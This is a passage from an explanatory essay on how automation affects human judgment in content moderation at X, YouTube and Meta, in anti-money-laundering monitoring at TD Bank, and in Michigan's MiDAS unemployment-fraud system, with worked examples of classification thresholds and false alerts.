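X also lets volunteers suggest changes to AI drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examined 211,850 ratings and suggestions on notes for 10,600 posts and found that experienced contributors dominated the feedback. The AI often adopted factual corrections and criticisms of sources, but rarely subjective judgments about policy. This process keeps experienced people involved but doesn't necessarily train new ones, so the greater danger, as on Wikipedia, may be a shortage of people to replace them.

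AI can also help people write better notes themselves. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes an experiment by Mohammadi and Yasseri with more than 800 participants. Those who received argumentative feedback from an AI model were more likely to produce high-quality notes. A platform that wanted to preserve its volunteers' skills could use AI to critique their notes rather than write them.

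### Do platforms train people out of self-government?

The media scholar Nathan Schneider argues in *Governable Spaces* (2024) that online life gives people very little practice at governing themselves. He calls the usual arrangement "implicit feudalism", because the software gives the person who starts a group, and the moderators that person appoints, nearly complete power over its members. Members can complain or leave, but they usually can't vote a moderator out or change the rules. Schneider thinks that people who spend much of their lives in such groups get used to being ruled, and that this weakens democracy offline too.

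He objects to unaccountable power, whether a person or a machine exercises it. A human moderator who can ban anyone at will gives members no more practice at governing themselves than a bot does. On this view, automation does the most harm when it replaces work that members used to share, and hardly any when a single moderator already decided everything.

People may, however, keep their online and offline habits separate. Someone who never questions a Reddit moderator may still be able to run a parents' association. The experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues gives Schneider some support, since the effects of a penalty seemed to carry over to later dealings with strangers. But it didn't test whether people become worse at making rules together. Offline clubs may not have trained many people to govern themselves either, if the same few members always ran them.

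Wikipedia is better evidence than X's Community Notes that people can govern themselves while using a great deal of automation. Its volunteers have governed a huge online community for more than two decades. They approve the bots and can stop them, and they wrote their own restrictions on AI. Community Notes volunteers have narrower powers. They can reject any note that an AI writes, but X decides whether AI may write notes at all, and DiResta found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

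## Company moderation at YouTube and Meta

Volunteers on X can reject an AI-written note. Users of YouTube and Meta's Facebook and Instagram have less say, because the companies write the rules and enforce them with software and paid reviewers. If automation erodes anyone's judgment here, it will be that of the reviewers, many of whom work for outside contractors. YouTube used far fewer reviewers for several months in 2020, then brought people back. Meta began replacing many of its contracted reviewers with AI in 2026.

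### How a platform decides what to remove

When someone uploads a post, a classifier, a program much like Wikipedia's ClueBot NG, scores how likely the post is to break a rule. If the score is above a high threshold, the software removes the post without human review. Posts with middling scores join a queue for human reviewers. The rest stay up, but a user's report can send one to the queue. Users can appeal the removal of their posts, and the platform then reviews the post again.

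A made-up example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose users upload 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break a rule, and the classifier scores them like this:

| Score | Posts that break the rule | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 400 | 20 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 200 | 1,300 |
| Below 0.50 | 100 | 97,480 |

The platform could use software alone, with one of three thresholds, or it could let software remove only posts that score 0.95 or more and have people review those between 0.50 and 0.95. In this example, the reviewers are right nine times out of ten.

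| Policy | Harmless posts removed | Violations missed | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes at 0.95 or more | 20 | 600 | 95% |
| Software removes at 0.80 or more | 220 | 300 | 76% |
| Software removes at 0.50 or more | 1,520 | 100 | 37% |
| Software removes at 0.95 or more, people check 0.50 to 0.95 | 170 | 150 | 83% |

Lowering the threshold catches more violations, but wrongful removals rise quickly because harmless posts are much more common than violations. Adding reviewers catches more violations and removes fewer harmless posts than the 0.80 threshold does, but they have to look at 2,000 posts. If the reviewers leave, the platform must miss more violations, remove more harmless posts, or both. It can avoid this only with a better classifier, which would give fewer harmless posts a high score and fewer violations a low one.

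### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, the pandemic kept most of YouTube's reviewers from their usual work. According to MyJoyOnline, the company said it could either limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle or "cast a wider net" and let software remove more videos on its own. YouTube chose the second option and warned creators to expect more removals.

The Jakarta Post's coverage gives the number of removals, MyJoyOnline the appeals, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* the reinstatements:

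| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |

(The first figure is approximate because The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) says only that removals nearly doubled.)

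Removals and appeals grew at about the same rate, so users were no more likely to appeal a removal than before. But their appeals succeeded twice as often, which suggests the software was making more mistakes. YouTube had expected this and said it had knowingly removed more harmless content in some sensitive policy areas out of caution. The company also put more resources into appeals, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), so faster handling may account for some of the extra reinstatements.

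The true number of mistakes was probably much higher than 161,000, because users challenged fewer than 3% of removals. Some of those who didn't challenge a removal presumably knew that their videos broke the rules, but others may have given up or never noticed that the video was gone.

Axios also reports that software was the first to detect 95% of the videos removed. YouTube could therefore still find suspicious videos without its reviewers, but it was short of people to judge which ones broke the rules.

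Later in 2020 YouTube brought human moderators back. YouGov, summarising an interview in the Financial Times, reports that the AI systems had been "over-zealous". Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, said that computers could not match people's grasp of cultural context. People resumed deciding more of the doubtful cases, but software still found most of them.

YouTube could do this within months largely because it still had its reviewers. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) described the change as a way for review teams to stay safely at home, so the company had not set out to replace them. The reviewers had applied much the same rules a few months earlier, and other staff had kept judging appeals in the meantime. Like the outages of Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot, the episode was short and left a trained reserve in place, so it provides little evidence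 of what reviewers would forget over several years.

Totals for removals and appeals combine the work of people and machines, so they would hide a small loss of skill among the returning reviewers. Detecting such a loss would require comparing the reviewers' error rates on similar videos before March and after their return.

### Meta narrows its filters

In January 2025 Meta chose to cut back its automated enforcement. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its filters had scanned for every kind of violation but would now scan only for illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on lesser violations only after somebody reported them. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* also quotes his promise that filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing content. In the example above, that means raising the threshold from 0.80 towards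 0.95.

The speed of the change suggests that automated enforcement is not always hard to withdraw. A classifier's owner can raise its threshold or narrow its scope at any time. Users could not have made this decision themselves, and they had no vote on it.

Meta's enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that violating content had remained low and largely unchanged in most areas. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objected that Meta was making fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. The removal figures support that objection. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam in early 2025, down from 730 million the quarter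 before, and fewer hateful posts than in any quarter since 2018. If software removes half as much content at the same error rate, it makes half as many mistakes without becoming more accurate.

Harmful content is harder to track. Meta measures its prevalence, an estimate of the share of views that go to violating posts. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, the figures and the company's explanations were:

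| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labelled samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

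Prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the rise cannot all be blamed on the decision of January 2025, because the change in labelling means that figures from before and after the summer of 2025 are not really comparable. Part of the rise does seem to come from the new policy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an increase in violent content that spring to the changes made to reduce mistakes, and adds that the company had since taken steps to limit it.

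Meta later began to publish precision, the share of removals that were correct (the last column of the example). This is a better measure of wrongful removals because a company can't improve it just by removing less of everything. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake, though fewer than one in every thousand posts was removed by mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

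The 2026 figures contain some evidence of both better software and a different threshold. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in six months. Meta credits the drop to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Overall precision held steady over roughly the same period, whereas a lower threshold would normally have caught more nudity but also led to more wrongful removals. However, the precision figure covers all of Meta's rules, so it could fail to show a change in one of them.

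Software can also fail everywhere at once. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

The 2025 policy gave ordinary users more responsibility, since Meta now relies on their reports to find lesser violations. Reporting a post to a company is a weak form of peer sanctioning, but it requires people to notice a breach and object to it. According to Social Media Today, Meta recorded about 30% fewer reports of bullying and harassment on Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year. The count alone doesn't show whether users saw less bullying or stopped bothering to report it.

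### Replacing contracted reviewers

Meta narrowed its filters in 2025. In March 2026, it announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement and rely less on outside vendors, whose workers check what the filters and users flag (Meta, 2026). People would still write the rules, test the models and play a key part in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

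In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that a model will take the lead only after it has consistently outperformed the existing methods in tests that compare it with the company's most experienced reviewers. In one early test, AI caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

Three months later, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already taken over half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. According to heise online's account of the report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta wanted AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. This goal is narrower than some headlines suggested. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes a target for review tasks. Automating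 90% of tasks does not necessarily mean dismissing 90% of reviewers, because the remaining cases are likely to take longer.

In Meta's internal tests, the LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations, which is a useful but not enormous gain. Some insiders told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company lacked good measures of their performance. Meta rejected the criticism and denied that the main purpose of the change was to help pay for its investments in AI.

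The moderation workforce has already shrunk. Meta reported about 7,700 moderators for the EU in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report, a fall of 23%, according to Social Media Today. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that 720 jobs were at risk at one Dublin contractor that moderated content and trained AI. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) reports that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May included jobs on its integrity teams, which deal with abuse of its platforms.

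There is a strong case for automating some of this work even if people lose skills as a result. Moderators have to watch killings, torture and child abuse closely enough to decide which rule a video breaks, and nobody should have to keep doing that just to stay in practice. RMIT cites one consultancy where 140 former moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder.

Still, Meta would find it harder than YouTube did to return to human review. YouTube could recall reviewers it had kept on. If Meta's models began to fail badly in, say, 2028, many of its former reviewers would have other jobs, and the contractors would have to recruit and train replacements. A rich company could probably hire thousands of people fairly quickly, so Meta might be short of reviewers for months rather than years. Experienced reviewers would take longer to replace, especially for languages and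 regions where Meta had only a few.

Meta intends to strengthen its in-house team of specialists, which could preserve official judgment among a smaller number of people. But if AI handles the routine cases, Meta will need another way to train new specialists, and it has not described one in its plans.

In some languages, Meta may have had little human moderation for automation to replace. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. For people whose language the company barely covered before, automated enforcement may be the first serious enforcement. Because of that earlier lack of coverage, Meta may also have few people who can notice when a model misreads a joke in their language.

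### Appeals under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) limits how far platforms can remove people from moderation decisions. A platform that takes down a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons and disclose whether it used automation. It must also offer a free complaints process in which suitably qualified staff supervise the decisions, so that software alone doesn't make them. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified outside body, though the platform doesn't have to accept the result.

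Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal process in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission reasonably treats this as a success for users' rights, because many of those posts and accounts would otherwise have stayed down. But 30% is not the platforms' error rate, because people who believe they were wronged are more likely to appeal.

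The law gives the public more control over procedure than over the rules themselves. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own rules, not in response to reports of illegal content. European legislators can require Meta to explain why it removed a photograph, but Meta mostly decides which lawful photographs its rules allow.

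Outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, while platforms of all kinds received an average of about 41 million internal appeals per half-year. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these outside bodies, describes its process in its *Transparency Report* (2026). A user submits a dispute for free, the centre asks the platform for the content, and its staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies. The centre made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, which took 65 days on average.

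In one case, Facebook removed a nude picture by a Czech photographer, who submitted a dispute in December 2025. The centre's staff saw that the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require, and recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta put the picture back in March 2026.

In 72% of decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default without judging the case. Where staff did review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 52% for posts the platform had removed and 63% for potentially harmful posts it had left up. The centre still gets no consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions, and a user who wins by default can remain banned.

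The centre was least able to review disputes about account suspensions. It received more than 5,000 eligible ones but could review the content in fewer than 150. Suspensions are among the decisions that Meta promises to keep people in charge of, but outsiders have had little chance to check how well those people judge.

### Do appeals keep people in practice?

Appeals could help preserve human judgment if people decided them with care. Across all platforms, there were 165 million appeals in two years, or about 226,000 a day. Careful review of each one would give thousands of reviewers constant practice on cases where somebody thought the first decision was wrong.

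People probably do not decide every appeal with care. The DSA requires staff to supervise complaint decisions, but a small team could supervise a model that drafts thousands of answers a day. Meta has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it did not mention appeals over single posts. According to heise online, Meta trained its LLMs partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions, so models may become good enough to handle more appeals.

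Appeals also reveal only some of the mistakes. Meta's precision figures imply that around 9% of Facebook's removals are wrong. If Facebook's users challenged 3% of removals, about the same share as YouTube's users did in 2020, appeals could correct no more than a third of the mistakes even if every appeal succeeded. Reviewers who work only on appeals would rarely see an ordinary correct removal. They would see missed violations only if users reported them and then complained when the platform did nothing.

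With random checks, people review a more representative part of the work. To estimate precision, Meta samples the posts it has acted against, and people label each one as a violation or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may judge the same post, with a third to settle any disagreement. The samples include mistakes that no user challenged. Finding missed violations requires a separate sample of posts that stayed up.

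These checks could also provide the measure of official judgment that YouTube's figures lack, if Meta gave its labellers some of the same old posts every year and published how often they disagreed. But people may not keep doing the labelling. In March 2026 Meta said it was also using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports would reflect the change.

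## Money-laundering software at banks

Banks check transactions much as Meta checks posts, with software picking out suspicious ones and people judging them. Meta chooses which lawful posts to look for, but the law requires banks to look for money laundering, the movement of criminal money so that it appears legitimate. TD Bank, the US arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in 2024 to failing in this duty. Its software had not checked most transactions for years, and investigators collected a detailed record of what its employees noticed.

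### From a legal duty to a report

The US Bank Secrecy Act requires every bank to have internal controls against laundering, a named officer in charge of them, staff training and independent testing. A bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Launderers split their deposits into smaller sums to avoid these reports, so banks must also report any activity worth $5,000 or more that they have reason to suspect. These suspicious activity reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that shares them with investigators.

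*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) explains that US law leaves suspicion vague on purpose, so that launderers can't rely on simple rules to avoid a report. But software needs exact instructions, which banks call scenarios. One scenario at TD looked for personal accounts that received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. When activity meets a scenario's thresholds, the software raises an alert. An analyst then clears the alert or passes it on for further investigation, which may end in a report. Branch staff can also refer a customer whose behaviour seems odd, so detection doesn't depend entirely on scenarios.

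### Why most alerts are false

Even very accurate software raises mostly false alerts if laundering is rare. Suppose a bank handles a million transactions, and its software is right 95% of the time about both laundering and legitimate payments:

| Laundering transactions | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1 in 100) | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
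| 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 100 (1 in 10,000) | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which Takáts also uses:

share correct = (a × p) ÷ (a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the share of transactions that are laundering and *a* is the software's accuracy.

Analysts can improve these odds a great deal. In the middle row, if they too are right 95% of the time, they pass on about 3,400 of the 50,900 alerts, and 27% of those are real. But this works only if the analysts and the software make different mistakes. An analyst who knows what a customer's business normally earns can correct the software, while one who sees only the alert adds little. The analysts also see about 50 false alerts for every real one, so they get far more practice at dismissing alerts than at recognising laundering.

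A false alert usually takes up a bank analyst's time, which is less serious than a government system wrongly accusing a citizen. Still, some innocent customers end up in reports. Takáts mentions Bob Dole, a former US presidential candidate.

### Scenarios that stood still at TD Bank

TD is the tenth-largest bank in the United States, with more than 1,100 branches. When it pleaded guilty, it accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as true. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) contains further findings that TD neither admitted nor denied.

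TD installed its monitoring software in 2008 with ready-made scenarios from the vendor, and FinCEN found that it had not considered whether they suited its products. From at least 2014 to late 2022, according to the Department of Justice, the bank added no scenarios and made no substantial changes to their thresholds, but it removed at least nine. (FinCEN counts a dozen additions between 2013 and 2015, so the standstill may have begun slightly later.)

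From January 2018 to April 2024, TD failed to run 92% of its transactions, or 74% by value, through the software. These 14.6 billion transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, included ordinary electronic payments between US banks, most cheques and transfers between accounts at TD. Many carried little risk, so these figures don't show how much laundering TD missed. The Department of Justice identified three money-laundering networks that moved about $670 million through the bank.

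Some of the monitoring TD did have was useless. TD began offering the payment service Zelle in 2017, and in 2020 it added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. Those scenarios were set to detect about $10,000 moving within five days, but Zelle customers could send no more than $10,000 in 30 days. In 2021, TD's executives nevertheless told the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that the bank was carrying out "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

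In 2011, TD had also switched off its scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. In the meantime, a group posing as jewellery and gold dealers deposited $122 million in cash into one account without triggering an alert. The old scenario would have produced about 161 alerts.

### What employees noticed

TD's employees saw many of these gaps. In 2012, some of them proposed scenarios for ordinary electronic payments, but an executive rejected them. Another employee raised the problem in 2019 and 2020 without success. In October 2021, a technologist asked a colleague on the anti-money-laundering team what "the bad guys" thought of the bank. The colleague replied "Easy target" and blamed the old scenarios.

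Branch staff could recognise laundering without software. Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through TD, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day, and Sze used other people's accounts. When one employee asked how this could not be money laundering, another answered, "oh it 100% is".

Branch employees' judgment had little effect, partly because the team that handled their referrals was understaffed. In August 2020, a manager allowed the team to tell branches that they did not need to send more referrals about certain customers, including Sze's network. Several employees concluded that the bank was willing to accept the activity, much as parents in Haifa may have learned from a small fine that their day-care centre was lenient.

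Information also failed to reach anyone who would act on it. The officer legally responsible for the anti-laundering programme received regular reports that singled out companies in Sze's network. She did not read them carefully because she wrongly thought other executives also received them. According to FinCEN, she also had no direct authority over the head of technology, who ran the monitoring system. When staff asked for a scenario designed for Zelle, managers replied that new scenarios were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely necessary.

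More reliance on human judgment would not necessarily have protected the bank, because other employees made the problem worse. Sze handed out more than $57,000 in gift cards, and branch staff often failed to refer his transactions. The bank filed 564 cash reports that left out his name, partly because its form automatically filled in the account holder's details. Five employees helped launderers open and run accounts, often for bribes.

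### Software or savings?

Cost-cutting and weak management explain most of what went wrong. TD expected every department to keep its budget level from year to year, which it called a "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on preventing laundering in the United States in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose about 26% over that period. FinCEN found that some managers in charge of investigations had no previous experience in the field. Human monitors alone, on the same budget, would also have missed a great deal.

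The case provides little evidence of deskilling. Nobody measured how well TD's analysts judged cases before and after 2008. Many employees could still recognise laundering but lacked the power to act on it.

However, automation made the failure easier to overlook. In 2018, TD had more than 70,000 overdue alerts, and internal reports marked the investigations unit "red". But a transaction that no scenario covered produced no alert, so it never appeared in a backlog. TD's reviews wrongly listed ordinary electronic payments as monitored for years, because nobody tested which transactions the software covered.

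The software also slowed changes. TD stopped changing its scenarios during an upgrade from late 2016 to the end of 2019, and again while it prepared to move to a new system. A manager could have told a team of human monitors to start checking Zelle payments the next morning. TD could have used people to fill the gaps in the meantime, but the Department of Justice found that it set up no effective manual checks.

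The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger warned about compliance software in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010). According to a review in Jotwell, he argued that programmers interpret the law when they turn it into code, often replacing a broad principle with a fixed rule. They do this in private, and managers who apply the law through the program may not fully understand how the code has changed it. This makes it hard for them to notice when the software's rule no longer serves the law's purpose.

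TD's Zelle thresholds are a good example of a bad interpretation hidden in code. The bank also kept monitoring a list of countries last updated in 2013, even as it revised its official list of high-risk countries. But several managers knew about the gaps and left them open to save money, so a lack of understanding was not the main problem. Bamberger's proposed remedies still fit the case: more transparency, regulators with better technical knowledge, and room for human judgment. An OCC examiner who compared the Zelle thresholds with Zelle's payment limits could have seen that the monitoring was nearly worthless.

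### The cost of rebuilding

TD agreed to pay $3.1 billion in total, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), more than its US bank's 2023 profit of about $2.3 billion. FinCEN appointed a monitor for four years and required a search of old transactions for suspicious activity that TD should have reported. Lowenstein Sandler's *TD Bank to Pay Historic $3 Billion Over AML Compliance Violations* (2024) explains that the bank could not open branches or increase its US assets without the OCC's permission. If the OCC was dissatisfied with TD's progress, it could make the bank shrink those assets by 7% a year.

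Under pressure from investigators, TD nearly doubled its anti-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. It estimated it would need almost three times as many people as before to handle the alerts from its new software. TD took much longer to replace the software. It began considering a new vendor in late 2019, chose a system in early 2021 and introduced the first part of it in August 2024, with more to follow in 2025.

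A large bank can therefore hire people quickly once it is willing to pay, so the loss of organisational capacity may be less permanent than critics of automation fear. But new staff may not be good at the work. When TD brought in contractors to clear an earlier backlog, some employees described the results as "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent work".

The repairs were still under way two years after the guilty plea. *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the bank still considered them essential in December 2026, though it was increasingly focused on controlling its costs. The bank remained profitable in the US despite the penalties. *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) reports that its US profits were growing rapidly and that it planned to open 100 new branches there.

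### Reports sent out of fear

Large penalties may make other banks report too much. In Takáts's model, a bank checks a transaction, sees an imperfect sign of whether it is laundering and decides whether to report it. The government then decides how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank, but a bank that reports an innocent customer pays nothing beyond the cost of the report. Once fines are high enough, the bank does best to report transactions that look harmless:

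fine at which this happens = cost of a report ÷ (chance that a harmless-looking transaction is laundering × chance that investigators would prove it)

In the middle row of the earlier example, the software raises no alert for 949,100 transactions, of which 50 are laundering, or about one in 19,000. If a report costs $50 and investigators would prove one in ten of those cases, reporting everything is cheaper for the bank once the fine for each missed case exceeds about $9.5 million. If the bank reports every transaction, investigators cannot use the reports to decide where to look. In the model, prosecutions then fall back to the level they would reach with no fines. Takáts calls this "crying wolf" and suggests lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report.

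He found some support in US figures. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines rose. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model, but prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after the terrorist attacks of September 2001.

Italian evidence suggests that pressure on banks can produce better information. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks that inspectors visited in 2012 and 2013 with banks they didn't visit. Inspections led to more reports, both high-quality and poor, especially when the authorities followed up with action, which ranged from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine. Takáts's model also predicts that moderate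 penalties help, so the Italian results don't rule out that banks would cry wolf under much harsher ones.

For most of the period, TD had the opposite problem. The $37.5 million in penalties it paid in 2013 for missing a fraud evidently did not deter it enough. But when branches sent more referrals than the bank could handle, TD told some branches to stop instead of hiring enough people to read the referrals, so it lost useful information.

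### AI between the alert and the analyst

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that no human workforce could screen this many transactions. TD's figures imply that it handled about 2.5 billion a year. At one minute each, checking them would take roughly 24,000 full-time employees, and the US bank had only about 27,000 staff. The Department of Justice regards automated monitoring as necessary for a bank of TD's size. Although a bank can't realistically go back to having people do the detection, it can keep staff who are able to judge alerts and correct the scenarios.

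AI can take over part of that judging too. A model can rank alerts by how likely they are to be real, close the least likely and leave the rest to analysts. Suppose it closes 80% of the 50,900 alerts in the earlier example, including 5% of the real ones. Analysts then have about 10,200 alerts to review, of which 9% are real instead of 1.9%. But the model has also closed about 48 real cases that no person has seen, and the bank won't learn of them unless somebody checks a sample of closed alerts.

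Banks already use a similar check on their scenarios. In threshold testing, analysts examine transactions just below a threshold to see whether the bank should have reported any of them. Another US bank settled with the Department of Justice in February 2018, partly because it had stopped this testing. TD's anti-laundering executives knew about the settlement, and one assured colleagues that TD tested its own scenarios. But TD had effectively stopped too, testing only one of about 40 scenarios between 2018 and 2022.

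US regulators also expect people to have real authority over the software. In its order against TD, FinCEN stresses that the board must give the responsible officer independence, resources and sufficient power, and that naming one is not enough. Bank of America has since agreed to a $1.2 billion deal with the Treasury over its own anti-laundering failures. According to Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*, the deal was a warning to compliance officers about relying on monitoring technology without proper oversight and in-house investigators who have the power to act.

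## Benefit and debt systems in Michigan and Denmark

TD Bank rebuilt its compliance staff within months once investigators forced it to spend the money. Public agencies usually have tighter budgets, and they can mistakenly take money directly from people's wages. Michigan's unemployment agency and Denmark's tax authority were both short of money when they launched enforcement software in the autumn of 2013. About two years later, both had to switch off the software's automatic decisions and then find out whether they still had the staff and records to do the work themselves.

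### From a mismatch to a fraud penalty

US states pay unemployment benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. In March 2011, Michigan shortened its benefits from 26 weeks to 20, and the same law paid for software to detect fraud, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The state's unemployment agency spent $47 million on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which went live in October 2013.

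The most detailed account of how it worked comes from *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in 2020. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", because it followed fixed decision rules that the agency had written:

1. MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported. If the two didn't match, it flagged the claim.
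2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
3. If no reply came in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Certain answers produced the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was not intentional.
4. It sent out notices demanding the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
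5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then arranged for the seizure of tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS could not assess it. One form asked claimants why they thought they were entitled to benefits. A lawyer for some claimants told Bridge Magazine that anyone who ticked "I needed the money" automatically counted as a fraudster.

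Many mismatches came from a practice called income spreading. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency divided the total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407 early in one quarter of 2014. His employer then laid him off, and he earned nothing more that quarter. Income spreading turned his earnings into about $724 a week, so he appeared to have been working while he claimed benefits. The agency told him he owed nearly $13,000.

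Failing to reply was weak evidence of fraud because many people never saw the questionnaire. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The following May, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. A year later, it treated her failure to reply as fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

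Agency examiners could do most of these steps themselves, and they opened many of the cases, but they had to apply the same decision rules as the computer. In one claimant's file, an employee opened three cases, and MiDAS then decided and closed each within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. Even under that plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a proposed decision. CSG also devised income spreading, and it urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on the claimant. The loss of examiners' discretion was therefore deliberate, since the agency's own advisers saw that discretion as a fault to correct.

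### The review of 62,784 findings

Fraud findings in Michigan rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014, according to figures in Bridge Magazine. They had already almost quadrupled between 2009 and 2012, from 2,822 to 10,535, so the agency was getting stricter before it began using MiDAS.

The agency later reviewed every finding from the MiDAS period that the claimant had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

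| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer had opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings. (The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered just over 20,000 fully automated cases.) Appeals had settled only 4,955 other cases, or about 7% of the total. The cases involved 49,910 people.

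A reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant owed nothing. The Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, said that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. That is hard to reconcile with an earlier progress report on the cases that involved staff, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), in which 72% of reversals were due to income spreading. The agency reversed those findings unless the employer could supply weekly wages, and many employers didn't cooperate. So some of these claimants may have been working while they claimed, but the agency couldn't prove it.

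The table seems to show that a human investigator roughly halved the error rate, from 85% to 44%, though 44% is still terrible for people whose job was to check. If the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, bad rules and bad data would account for 44 of the computer's 85 percentage points, and the lack of an investigator for the other 41. But the groups probably weren't alike, since the agency didn't choose at random which cases its investigators saw.

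It is impossible to say whether these investigators were worse than their predecessors, because nobody reviewed the findings from before 2013 in the same way.

### Layoffs a year before the launch

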